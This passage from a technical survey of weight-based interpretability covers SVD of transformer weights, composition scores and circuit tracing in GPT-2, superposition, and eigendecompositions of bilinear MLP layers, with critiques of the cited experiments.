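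The top tokens may share a clear theme but describe little of the vector. If the roughly 50,000 token scores were random, the top 20 would account for only about 0.5% of their total squared size. One check is the kurtosis of the scores, which measures how much a few extreme values dominate and is 3 for a Gaussian distribution. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared neurons known to promote a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. A themed list deserves much less confidence when the direction's kurtosis is near 3.

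Removing a term from the matrix gives stronger evidence. When Millidge and Black deleted the fire term from its head, the probability of "fire" fell substantially on a prompt where that word was expected. Deleting the ice term raised the probability of "fire". But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many components contribute to the same prediction.

### Newer work on labelling

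*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the SVD to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. The paper writes vectors as rows, so the left singular vectors are a head's input directions.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) decomposes the MLP matrices of the GPT-2 models into units called detector-effector units. Each unit is one term of a matrix's SVD, in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and the other encodes the output. The paper also measures each unit's direct contribution to a prediction. The method needs no training and is orders of magnitude faster than approaches that train a separate model to explain the network. However, the MLP applies a non-linear function between its two matrices, so a unit in the first doesn't feed one particular unit in the second. Bilinear layers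 have no such function and can be decomposed as a whole into eigenvectors.

The unembedding matrix is even simpler to read because each of its outputs already corresponds to a token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposes this matrix in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The decomposition takes five lines of code. For each of the first 30 singular vectors, the paper takes the top 20 tokens and computes the average cosine similarity between their rows of the matrix.

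| Model | Mean cosine over 30 vectors | First singular value ÷ second | Example of a coherent cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.14 | 1.90 | Punctuation and common function words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 3.82 | English spellings with the old long "s" |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.25 | 5.92 | Korean characters |

Miyashita interprets these differences as evidence about the training data, for example that Gemma learned from many digitised old books. This is possible, but token rarity could also explain the differences. Training pushes the rows of tokens that almost never occur in roughly the same direction, away from the model's current representation, so these rows can become nearly parallel whatever the tokens mean. A cluster of archaic spellings with an average cosine of 0.88 might therefore reflect how rarely those spellings occurred in training.

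The ratios of singular values also need careful interpretation, because the average row of the unembedding can greatly increase the first value. Miyashita decomposed the raw matrix, without subtracting that row or folding in the learned scales of the final normalisation. Part of the difference between 1.90 and 5.92 may therefore have no effect on what the models predict.

Miyashita also found clusters of offensive vocabulary in Qwen, in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions, and proposes this analysis as a standard safety check before release. The result shows that later training left those directions in place. But a model needs output vectors for offensive words even if it never uses them, so their presence is weak evidence of how often the model uses those words.

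In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) question whether the SVD of a whole matrix is the right starting point. They divide a matrix's input columns into blocks, usually of 512, and take the top two terms from the SVD of each block. They run Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia text and measure the share of the matrix's actual output that lies along each output direction, minus the share along a random direction. For the second MLP matrix in layer 12, the average is 0.122 for the blocks and 0.015 for the same number of terms from the whole matrix. They find a similar advantage in nearly every layer.

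The setup of this comparison favours the blocks. The matrix has 9,216 input columns, so the default settings give 18 blocks and 36 directions. The 36 output directions of an ordinary SVD are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average can't exceed 0.028. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so 36 near-copies of one important direction would score very well. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the output each set of directions can reconstruct together.

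In a separate experiment that is more useful for labelling, Manvi and Tajreen added output directions to the residual stream and checked whether the logits changed as predicted from the unembedding. For the second MLP matrix, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was between about $-0.03$ and 0.07 in the first six layers, and 0.91 in the last. Token labels for early output directions therefore poorly predict what those directions do, even if the words share an obvious theme.

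### Tracing communication between heads

An attention head can affect a later one by writing to a direction that the later head reads. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score to detect this from the weights:

$$\text{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_2 W_1\|_F}{\|W_2\|_F\, \|W_1\|_F}.$$

Here $W_1$ is the OV circuit of the earlier head, and $W_2$ depends on which part of the later head receives the information. For value composition, which changes what the later head copies, $W_2$ is the later head's OV circuit. Key and query composition change where the later head attends. $W_2$ is that head's QK matrix for key composition and the transpose of the QK matrix for query composition.

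The SVD shows what the score measures. Let $u_i$ and $\sigma_i$ be the output directions and gains of $W_1$, and let $q_j$ and $\tau_j$ be the input directions and gains of $W_2$. Then

$$\text{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \sigma_i^2\, \tau_j^2\, (q_j \cdot u_i)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \sum_j \tau_j^2}.$$

The squared score is a weighted average of the squared cosines between every direction the first head writes and every direction the second head reads. Two heads of width 64 have 4,096 pairs of these directions. In GPT-2 Small, random directions have an average squared cosine of 1/768, so unrelated heads should score about the square root of that, 0.036.

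Suppose that all the gains are equal and that two heads share exactly one direction, while their other directions are unrelated. One of the 4,096 squared cosines is then 1, which raises the score only to 0.039. Scores for real heads differ by more than this for many other reasons, such as a common tendency to write to a few large directions of the stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that pairs of heads known to interact in GPT-2 Small did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

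Their solution is to score one term of the earlier head at a time. For a single term $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, the singular value $\sigma_i$ cancels and the score becomes $\|W_2 u_i\| / \|W_2\|_F$, so a term can stand out even if its singular value is small. In the example, the shared direction now scores 0.125, while the others stay near 0.036.

Merullo and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification, in which the model must complete a sentence like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified a mover head that copies a name and several inhibition heads that steer it away from the repeated name. In layer 8, one term of inhibition head 6 had a composition score with the mover head that was 5 standard deviations above the average for the inhibition head's terms. The other inhibition heads each had one dominant term too. A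 head that detects repeated tokens passed information to the inhibition heads through two terms.

To check that these terms matter, they set one singular value at a time to zero and measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring term of an inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for one of the four heads. Keeping only that term in each head lowered the difference from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the term with the largest singular value lowered it to 0.04, so the size of a singular value was a poor guide to its importance for tracing communication.

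Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of the chosen direction also controlled the mover head. The multiple's sign determined whether the first or second name in the sentence was suppressed, whatever the names were. The direction therefore encodes a name's position rather than the name itself, which token labels would be unlikely to reveal. Swapping these components between prompts with different correct names removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original answer, but changed the answer only 35% of the time. For a direction optimised for this purpose, the figures were 111.5% and 45.1%, so the directions from the weights were nearly as effective.

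The same directions also affected a different task, in which the model must name the item missing from a repeated shopping list. Three inhibition terms, one from each of three heads, formed a space in which different regions made the mover head attend to different items. Setting the terms to values in the region for the correct item raised accuracy with three items from 64% to 86%. This intervention used the position of the correct answer, so the gain shows only that the directions control which item the model chooses. The regions began to break up at around nine or ten items, which may help explain why the model fails on long lists.

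Merullo and colleagues did not find dominant terms in the best-known form of communication between heads, from a previous-token head to an induction head. This may be because the message is a token's identity, which is unlikely to fit into one or two dimensions. A search for dominant terms will miss messages that use many directions.

They also tried to discover circuits without running the model. Starting from one inhibition term, they recovered many of the heads in the known circuit and found a strong new connection to the mover head from head 3 of layer 8. That head attends to nouns that fit the current verb, such as "pork" after "eating" but not after "drinking". Adding its output direction to the stream changed the mover head's attention only slightly and inconsistently. A high composition score shows that two heads could communicate, but tests on real inputs are needed to show whether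 they do.

The analysis leaves out query and key composition for models with rotary position embeddings, although a researcher could still compute the score at a fixed distance between tokens.

### Choosing terms by input or task

The same head may use different terms on different inputs, which a score computed from weights can't detect. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, instead decompose each attention score, before scaling, as

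$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_i)(v_k \cdot x_j).$$

In GPT-2 Small this gives 64 contributions for each pair of tokens, some positive and some negative. Franco and Crovella discard the largest possible set of contributions whose sum is zero or less, and treat the rest as the signal. Usually 20 or fewer contributions remained, and often only two or three.

That small number is weaker evidence of sparsity than it seems. Even if the 64 contributions were independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, the rule would keep only about four of them when their total was one standard deviation above zero, and about nine when it was two. The same terms recurred across 256 prompts, which is more convincing evidence. The inhibition head in layer 8 repeatedly used about six terms, and a previous-token head used mainly one. The head that detects repeated tokens used many,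 as expected if it has to compare whole tokens.

Once they have the terms, Franco and Crovella measure how much each earlier head wrote along those directions and trace the signal backwards. This takes one run of the model on each prompt, with no altered prompts for comparison. Nearly every earlier head seemed to contribute to the mover heads when they used all the directions, but the layer 8 inhibition head stood out when they used only the selected ones. After they filtered the resulting graph down to its most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the graph belonged to the previously known circuit, and the graph contained 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the other heads may be errors, but some may be parts of the circuit that earlier work missed.

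They then removed or strengthened the signal on individual connections. Removing it made the model worse at the task in almost all the cases they tested, and strengthening it made the model better. These changes were tiny, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the altered and original vectors. The method follows only heads that put more than half their attention on one token, and it ignores the MLPs and attention to the first token.

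Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, choose terms by task instead. They multiply every singular value in GPT-2 Small by a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1, and train these numbers to minimise

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

The first part of the objective penalises any difference between the original and masked models' predictions, and the second rewards switching terms off. In the OV circuits and MLPs, matching activations from a slightly altered prompt replace whatever a mask removes, so that later layers still receive realistic inputs.

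For indirect object identification, about 9% of the terms gave an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. For choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. On a task about which years come later than a given one, about 5% gave an exact-match score of only 0.33. Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact as minimal, but that doesn't seem right for the third task.

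The chosen terms reproduced the model's predictions much better than the terms with the largest singular values or randomly selected terms. This agrees with the results on inhibition heads. However, masks trained over a random rotation of the same directions might also work well, so this comparison doesn't show that the SVD found the model's natural units.

Ahmad and colleagues also examined the QK circuit of head 6 in layer 9, which earlier work had described only as a mover head. Its seventh term gave names positive scores, averaging 3.5, and action words negative ones, averaging $-4.4$. Its top term responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. In a separate test, they swapped the values along gender-related directions and could switch the model's prediction between "he" and "she", but doing so reliably also required multiplying the singular values by large factors, such as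 20. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but an effect that needs such large factors is weaker evidence that they normally do.

### More features than dimensions

Perpendicular singular vectors can't match every feature of a network in superposition. The problem already appears with three features in a plane, pointing along unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1, 0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

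If these are the columns of a weight matrix $W$, its output directions are the eigenvectors of

$$WW^\top = f_1 f_1^\top + f_2 f_2^\top + f_3 f_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. Software will return two perpendicular vectors, but the matrix doesn't determine which two, and at most one of them can match a feature.

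Making the features unequal breaks the tie between the eigenvalues but doesn't solve the problem. If $f_1$ is 10% longer, the eigenvalues become 1.71 and 1.5, with eigenvectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The first eigenvector now matches $f_1$. The second has a cosine of 0.87 with $f_2$ and $-0.87$ with $f_3$, so its token list would have one feature at the top and the other at the bottom. A researcher could easily conclude that the network treats $f_2$ and $f_3$ as opposites, even though they are only 120 degrees apart, the same angle that separates each of them from $f_1$. Some of the contrasts people find in singular vectors, possibly including fire and ice, could arise this way.

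In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) reply that the eigenspaces can be informative even when the individual eigenvectors are not. They imagine a network that stores five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form the triangle above, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the third axis. $WW^\top$ then has eigenvalue 1.5 on the triangle's plane and 2 on the third axis. The decomposition separates the two games regardless of the order in which the features are listed.

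They also prove that this happens under a particular condition. Define the share of a dimension that feature $i$ uses as

$$D_i = \frac{\|f_i\|^4}{\sum_j (f_i \cdot f_j)^2}.$$

Each feature in the triangle uses $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$ of a dimension, and "heads" and "tails" use 1/2 each, for a total of 3. In general the total can't exceed the rank of $W$. To see why, write $F = WW^\top$ and let $F^+$ be its pseudoinverse, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the rest at zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

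$$\|f_i\|^4 \le (f_i^\top F f_i)(f_i^\top F^+ f_i).$$

Since $f_i^\top F f_i$ is the denominator of $D_i$, this means that $D_i \le f_i^\top F^+ f_i$, and the right-hand sides add up to the rank. If the $D_i$ also add up to the rank, every inequality must be an equality. This happens only if every feature is an eigenvector of $F$, and so lies within one eigenspace.

In 3,200 small networks trained to store 1,024 artificial features in 16 to 512 dimensions, the total came very close to this maximum. In most of the exceptions, features were rarely active and some spread over several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they checked the condition only in such toy models. Every column of $W$ in those models is a feature by design, but nobody has a list of the features in a language model. Different groups of features can also share an eigenvalue. For example, two triangles in perpendicular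 planes would both have eigenvalue 1.5 and merge into a single four-dimensional eigenspace.

So the eigenspaces can sometimes show which features belong together, but recovering the features themselves requires more information than $WW^\top$ contains.

### Alternatives to perpendicular directions

Sparse autoencoders get that information from activations. They learn a dictionary with many more directions than the stream has dimensions, and are trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few of them. If the three features in the triangle usually occur one at a time, the activations form three spokes, and a sparse dictionary can find all three, even though the covariance matrix of the same data can have two equal eigenvalues and no preferred direction.

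Learning a dictionary of features takes a large amount of training, and the dictionary is separate from the network's weights. A list of individual features also leaves out how they are arranged. Ivanov and colleagues cite a study in which controlling refusals in a small Gemma model meant removing 2,538 dictionary features, and they suggest that refusal depends more on groups of features than on single ones.

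Avrahamy and colleagues look for non-perpendicular directions using only the weights. Their method, ROTATE, starts with an MLP neuron's weight vector and rotates it to increase the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks the tokens it has found and repeats the search, 50 times in their main experiments. To test the directions, they had a language model write texts that did and didn't match each direction's description. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, 46 to 71% of directions passed, compared with 33 to 49% for features from existing sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25% for a random baseline. The autoencoders had been trained on the residual stream and not to explain neurons, which probably lowered their pass rates. Because ROTATE depends on the vocabulary,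 it would work poorly for something like the position signal in the inhibition heads.

Parameter decomposition keeps the rank-one terms of the SVD but drops the requirement that they be perpendicular, and allows more of them than the rank of the matrix. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a matrix then has many possible decompositions, and the weights alone can't determine which one describes the model's computation. They use activations to choose. Each component reads along $v_c$, writes along $u_c$, and has a gate $g_c$ that decides whether it is active on a given token:

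$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\, (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c .$$

The gates are trained together with a sparse dictionary of activations, so that each component is paired with one activation feature. Of the tens of thousands of components, about 32 are active on a typical token.

An AI judge tested each component's interpretability by trying to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activate the component and one that doesn't. On an MLP matrix in Gemma-2-2B, the judge was right 62% of the time. For components from VPD, an earlier parameter decomposition method, it was right 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing. In GPT-2 Small, the method found components for moving names, inhibition and detecting repeated names in the heads where earlier work had located those functions.

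These experiments did not include the SVD, so they don't show how much interpretability the extra computation adds. Cao and colleagues trained on 2 billion tokens for each matrix and evaluated one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. An SVD of the same matrix takes seconds or minutes, so it is a reasonable way to decide where to use the slower methods.

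## Decomposing MLP layers as quadratic functions

The SVD of an MLP's weights describes each matrix separately and ignores the non-linear function between them. Replacing that function with multiplication turns the layer's output into a set of quadratic forms, each with its own eigenvectors. This decomposition is exact, but it only applies to networks that were built or retrained this way.

### Why an elementwise non-linearity is hard to read

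If we leave out constants, the output of an ordinary MLP along a direction $u$ is $\sum_a c_a\, g(w_a \cdot x)$, where $w_a$ is the direction that neuron $a$ reads and $c_a$ is how strongly it writes along $u$. A common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises its output by 1 if $x_2 = 0$, but has no effect if $x_2 = -3$. The weight on $x_1$ is the same in both cases, so we need to know the rest of the input to work out what $x_1$ does. We also can't add the weights of several neurons to find their combined effect, because each neuron applies $g$ before the outputs are summed.

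A bilinear layer has two input matrices, $W$ and $V$. It multiplies their outputs entry by entry and then applies an output matrix $P$:

$$y = P\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big].$$

If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are row $a$ of $W$ and $V$, hidden unit $a$ computes

$$(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top w_a v_a^\top x .$$

This is a quadratic form. We can add quadratic forms by adding their matrices, so we can combine any number of hidden units before seeing an input.

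### From an output direction to eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, start by choosing an output direction $u$, such as the unembedding vector of a token. If $p_a$ is column $a$ of $P$, the output along $u$ is

$$u \cdot y = x^\top Q x, \qquad Q = \sum_a (u \cdot p_a)\, w_a v_a^\top .$$

They call $Q$ an interaction matrix, because its entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the weight on the product $x_i x_j$. The products $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are equal, so only the sum of the two matching entries matters, and we can replace $Q$ with its symmetric part, $\frac12(Q + Q^\top)$. The part this removes satisfies $A^\top = -A$, so $x^\top A x = -x^\top A x$, which must be zero. The spectral theorem then gives perpendicular unit eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

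$$u \cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

Each term depends on a single direction, with no products between different eigenvectors.

The simplest useful example is a layer that multiplies two inputs, $x_1 x_2$. Its interaction matrix and symmetric part are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

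The symmetric part has eigenvalue $+\frac12$ along $(1,1)$ and $-\frac12$ along $(1,-1)$. After scaling the eigenvectors to length one, we get

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 .$$

For the input $(3,2)$, this is $6.25 - 0.25 = 6$. For $(3,0)$, the terms are 2.25 and $-2.25$, which cancel. We would therefore expect an AND-like computation, in which neither input has an effect alone, to have a pair of eigenvalues of similar size and opposite sign. Taking the symmetric part first is important because the original matrix, like $N$ earlier, has only zero eigenvalues.

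The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary because its projection is squared, so $e_i$ and $-e_i$ give the same term. If the eigenvalue is positive, the term can only raise the output along $u$, and if the eigenvalue is negative, the term can only lower it. A bilinear layer without constants therefore gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, whereas reversing the input to a term of an ordinary SVD reverses its output.

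Adding constants to the two products removes this restriction:

$$(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx + c \odot Wx + b \odot Vx + b \odot c .$$

The two middle terms are linear in $x$, so they change sign when $x$ does. The method still works if we append a 1 to every input and the constants to the weight matrices. Pearce and colleagues left constants out of most of their models because doing so didn't harm performance.

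The eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues give the best low-rank approximation to $Q$, but as with singular values, they aren't necessarily the most important on real data. The size of the input's projection onto each eigenvector matters even more here because it is squared.

### Digits and clothing

Pearce and colleagues first tested the method on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). They used each class's unembedding vector as $u$ and converted the eigenvectors into images through the embedding weights. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors matched the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two matched the bottom part. Some negative eigenvectors matched strokes that would make the image a different digit. The clothing eigenvectors mostly matched edges, such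 as those around the gap between trouser legs.

Each picture has positive and negative regions. An input that overlaps strongly with only one of them produces a large term, but an input that overlaps equally with both produces a term near zero. The colours therefore show a contrast between the regions, not which pixels are evidence for or against the digit.

Interpreting one eigenvector alone can also be misleading. In the earlier paper *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) found that the three images with the largest values for the top positive eigenvector of "1" were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector matched a horizontal line across the middle of the image, so it probably cancels the effect on 4s. In another case, a badly drawn 5 produced similar positive contributions for 5, 6 and 8, and the network classified it correctly because the negative terms reduced the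 score for 5 the least.

The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9 depending on the model's size. They can be compared directly because they all use pixels as coordinates. Most of the eigenvectors were also unnecessary for accuracy. In the earlier paper, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit in a model of width 300 reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. MNIST is an easy dataset, so this is weak evidence that ten would be enough on other datasets.

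When the network was trained without added noise, its eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that are almost never used, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding noise to the inputs removed most of these artefacts. Weight decay reduced the number of large eigenvalues but barely changed how the eigenvectors looked.

Pearce and colleagues also tested cause and effect by using the eigenvectors to construct masks that, when added to an image, push the classifier towards a chosen digit. They used a pseudoinverse so that each mask activates one chosen eigenvector and none of the others in the set, since eigenvectors for different digits can overlap. The masks reduced accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled. In the network trained without noise, the masks could do this using only the rarely used edge pixels. Constructing the masks required no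 training and no runs of the model.

### A hidden rule that fits in one eigenvector

The method was especially successful on a task from a 2023 interpretability challenge. A classifier had to answer "true" if an image resembled either a particular handwritten 1 or the same image with black and white swapped. Earlier researchers had needed the dataset, a hint and several techniques to work out the rule in the challenge's original network.

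Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same rule and chose the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as $u$. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector closely resembled the target image. One eigenvector is enough because the target and its negative give projections of opposite sign, which become equal when squared. This network did need constants, since it had to learn a threshold for how much similarity counts as "true".

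The result shows that the method can recover a whole algorithm from weights, but the rule suits a quadratic layer unusually well. The method could not have solved the original challenge, because that network was not bilinear.

### Language models

Choosing a good output direction is harder in a language model. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg studied a one-layer model trained on simple children's stories and first used the unembedding vector of "swim" as the output direction. The eigenvectors mostly reflected grammar that would suit any verb. Subtracting the average vector for nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", gave more specific results. One positive eigenvector had its largest values when the subject was an aquatic animal, and one negative eigenvector did for water in other contexts, such as rain and puddles. But the top positive eigenvector combined phrases such as "love to" with phrases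 about putting on clothes, probably because "swim" can also begin "swimsuit".

In deeper models, the output of a middle layer has no obvious connection to individual tokens, so Pearce and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders as output directions. In a six-layer model, they examined a feature that is active on words such as "not" and raises the probability of words such as "good" and "safe". Its strongest interactions were between features for negation and features that raise the probability of words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature had much effect alone, but when both were present, the layer reversed the expected sentiment.

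The two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and $-0.66$, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, like the pair for $x_1 x_2$. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation feature increases the positive term. When the output feature was active, the sum of these two terms correlated at 0.76 with its value, accounting for a little over half of its variance. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

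They also tested many other features in three models. With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65 when a feature was active, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features. However, these figures depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one experiment, training it 16 times as long raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. A low correlation might therefore mean that the features are poor, even if the layer has a simple structure.

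The eigenvectors of one interaction matrix must also be perpendicular, so they have the same difficulty with superposition as singular vectors. Each output direction has its own set of eigenvectors, and these sets can overlap, but each set may still split or combine features.

### Without a known output direction

If no output direction is available, we can use a higher-order SVD to find the directions that matter most to the layer as a whole. The layer has one symmetric interaction matrix for each output coordinate. For a layer with $m$ outputs and $d$ inputs, we write each interaction matrix as a row of $d^2$ numbers, stack the rows into an $m \times d^2$ matrix and compute its ordinary SVD. Each term has an output direction $u_i$, a singular value $\sigma_i$ and a list of $d^2$ numbers that we can fold back into an interaction matrix $Q_i$:

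$$y = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (x^\top Q_i x)\, u_i .$$

We then find the eigenvectors of each $Q_i$.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, $3x_1x_2$ and $4x_1x_2$. Decomposing each output separately would give the same two eigenvectors twice. The higher-order SVD gives a single term with output direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and singular value 3.54. The output along this direction is $5x_1x_2$, and the term's interaction matrix has eigenvalues $\pm 0.71$ along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

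As in any SVD, the signs of $u_i$ and $Q_i$ can be flipped together, so a positive eigenvalue of $Q_i$ now only means that its term pushes the output towards whichever $u_i$ the software returned.

The large matrix is also unnecessary. The output directions are the eigenvectors of the $m \times m$ matrix $PKP^\top$, where

$$K = \tfrac12\big[(WW^\top)\odot(VV^\top) + (WV^\top)\odot(VW^\top)\big],$$

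and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, this avoids storing a matrix with 134 million entries.

On MNIST, the most important output direction separated digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a strong horizontal one, especially 5. The next depended on the direction of the top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues found the results no clearer than those for individual digits, but they expect the method to be more useful when there are many outputs.

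### Using the method on existing models

Most current language models use a gated layer, $P[(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)]$, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. It differs from a bilinear layer only in having $\sigma$, which prevents an exact decomposition. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) points out that the layer is piecewise quadratic if $\sigma$ is ReLU. Each hidden unit then computes $(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x)$ when $v_a \cdot x$ is positive and zero otherwise. Each input therefore has an exact interaction matrix, but the matrix may differ between inputs. The smoother functions in most deployed models don't give regions where the layer is exactly quadratic.

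Training a bilinear model from the start seems to reduce performance only slightly at small scales. The bilinear version of the six-layer model had a loss of 1.337. The version with SwiGLU, a common gated layer, had a loss of 1.321 when trained on the same amount of data and 1.336 when trained for the same time. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) replaced both the MLPs and the attention of 500-million-parameter models with bilinear versions. The bilinear models needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss, but Riggs estimates that the difference could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. Neither result shows how bilinear versions of the largest current models would perform.

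*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch, but fine-tuning is a possible alternative. The non-linear function in SwiGLU is

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-\beta z}},$$

usually with $\beta = 1$. When $\beta = 0$, it is just $z/2$, and the layer is bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a model fine-tuned normally on the same data, and the gap was still shrinking. TinyLlama's original training used 3 trillion tokens, so the conversion was cheap. But they measured only the loss. The converted model may compute its answers differently, so a circuit found in it would still need testing in the original.

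Another option is to leave the model alone and approximate its layers with quadratics. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derive formulas for the best approximation when the inputs are Gaussian. For a single ReLU and a standard Gaussian input, it is

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \approx 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z^2 .$$

This explains about 97% of the variance, but gives 0.49 instead of 0 at $z = -3$. In an MNIST classifier, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's output. Since the figure is similar for a single ReLU, the MNIST result is weaker evidence of simple learned structure than it may seem.

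Belrose and Rigg also showed that the linear part of the approximation matters to the original network. Removing the linear part's top four singular directions from the images reduced accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it to near chance, although people could still read the digits. They left applying the method to transformers for future work. A general quadratic fit requires the covariances between all pairs of products, which even for MNIST means a matrix with 95 billion entries. They avoided computing this matrix by starting from a simpler Gaussian assumption and then adjusting the fit by training.

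### Deeper bilinear networks

Two bilinear layers in a row compute polynomials of degree 4, and $L$ layers compute degree $2^L$. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg decomposed such a network by using each eigenvector in one layer as the output direction for the layer below. The decomposition is exact, but the number of eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. Two layers of width 300 give up to 90,000 eigenvectors for each output.

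*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by finding one set of important directions for each hidden layer. The method first rewrites the weights so that each layer below the output has an orthonormal form, moving whatever remains into the next layer. It then computes the eigenvectors of a matrix that measures how much each hidden direction affects the final output, and discards those with small eigenvalues.

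In a three-layer bilinear classifier for photographs of house numbers, removing about 70% of the hidden dimensions caused no loss of accuracy. The effective number of dimensions between layers was 2.1 at the first hidden layer and 5.7 at the last, while an SVD of each layer alone gave 83.4 and 229.2. A layer can compute many directions that later layers don't use, and an SVD of that layer alone can't detect this. The bilinear network was less accurate than a similar ReLU network, at 85.4% compared with 87.3%.

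Bilinear networks can also be compared without data. Two layers that compute $x_1x_2$ may have $W$ and $V$ swapped, so the cosine similarity between their weights is 0, but their symmetric interaction matrices are identical. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, generalise this comparison to deep networks, including transformers with bilinear attention. They tested it by training a house-number classifier to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96% of the time, but comparing outputs on ordinary images barely revealed the change. Comparing the interaction tensors revealed it more clearly, especially for the output "9". This comparison requires an earlier version of the network without the trigger, so it wouldn't find a backdoor if only the final model were available.

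### Quadratic features of activations

The same mathematics can describe activations in ordinary models. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) trains an autoencoder to reconstruct the products of all pairs of activations, $xx^\top$, from a smaller set of quadratic features. Each feature has the form $x^\top F x$, so the eigenvectors of $F$ show which directions the feature uses.

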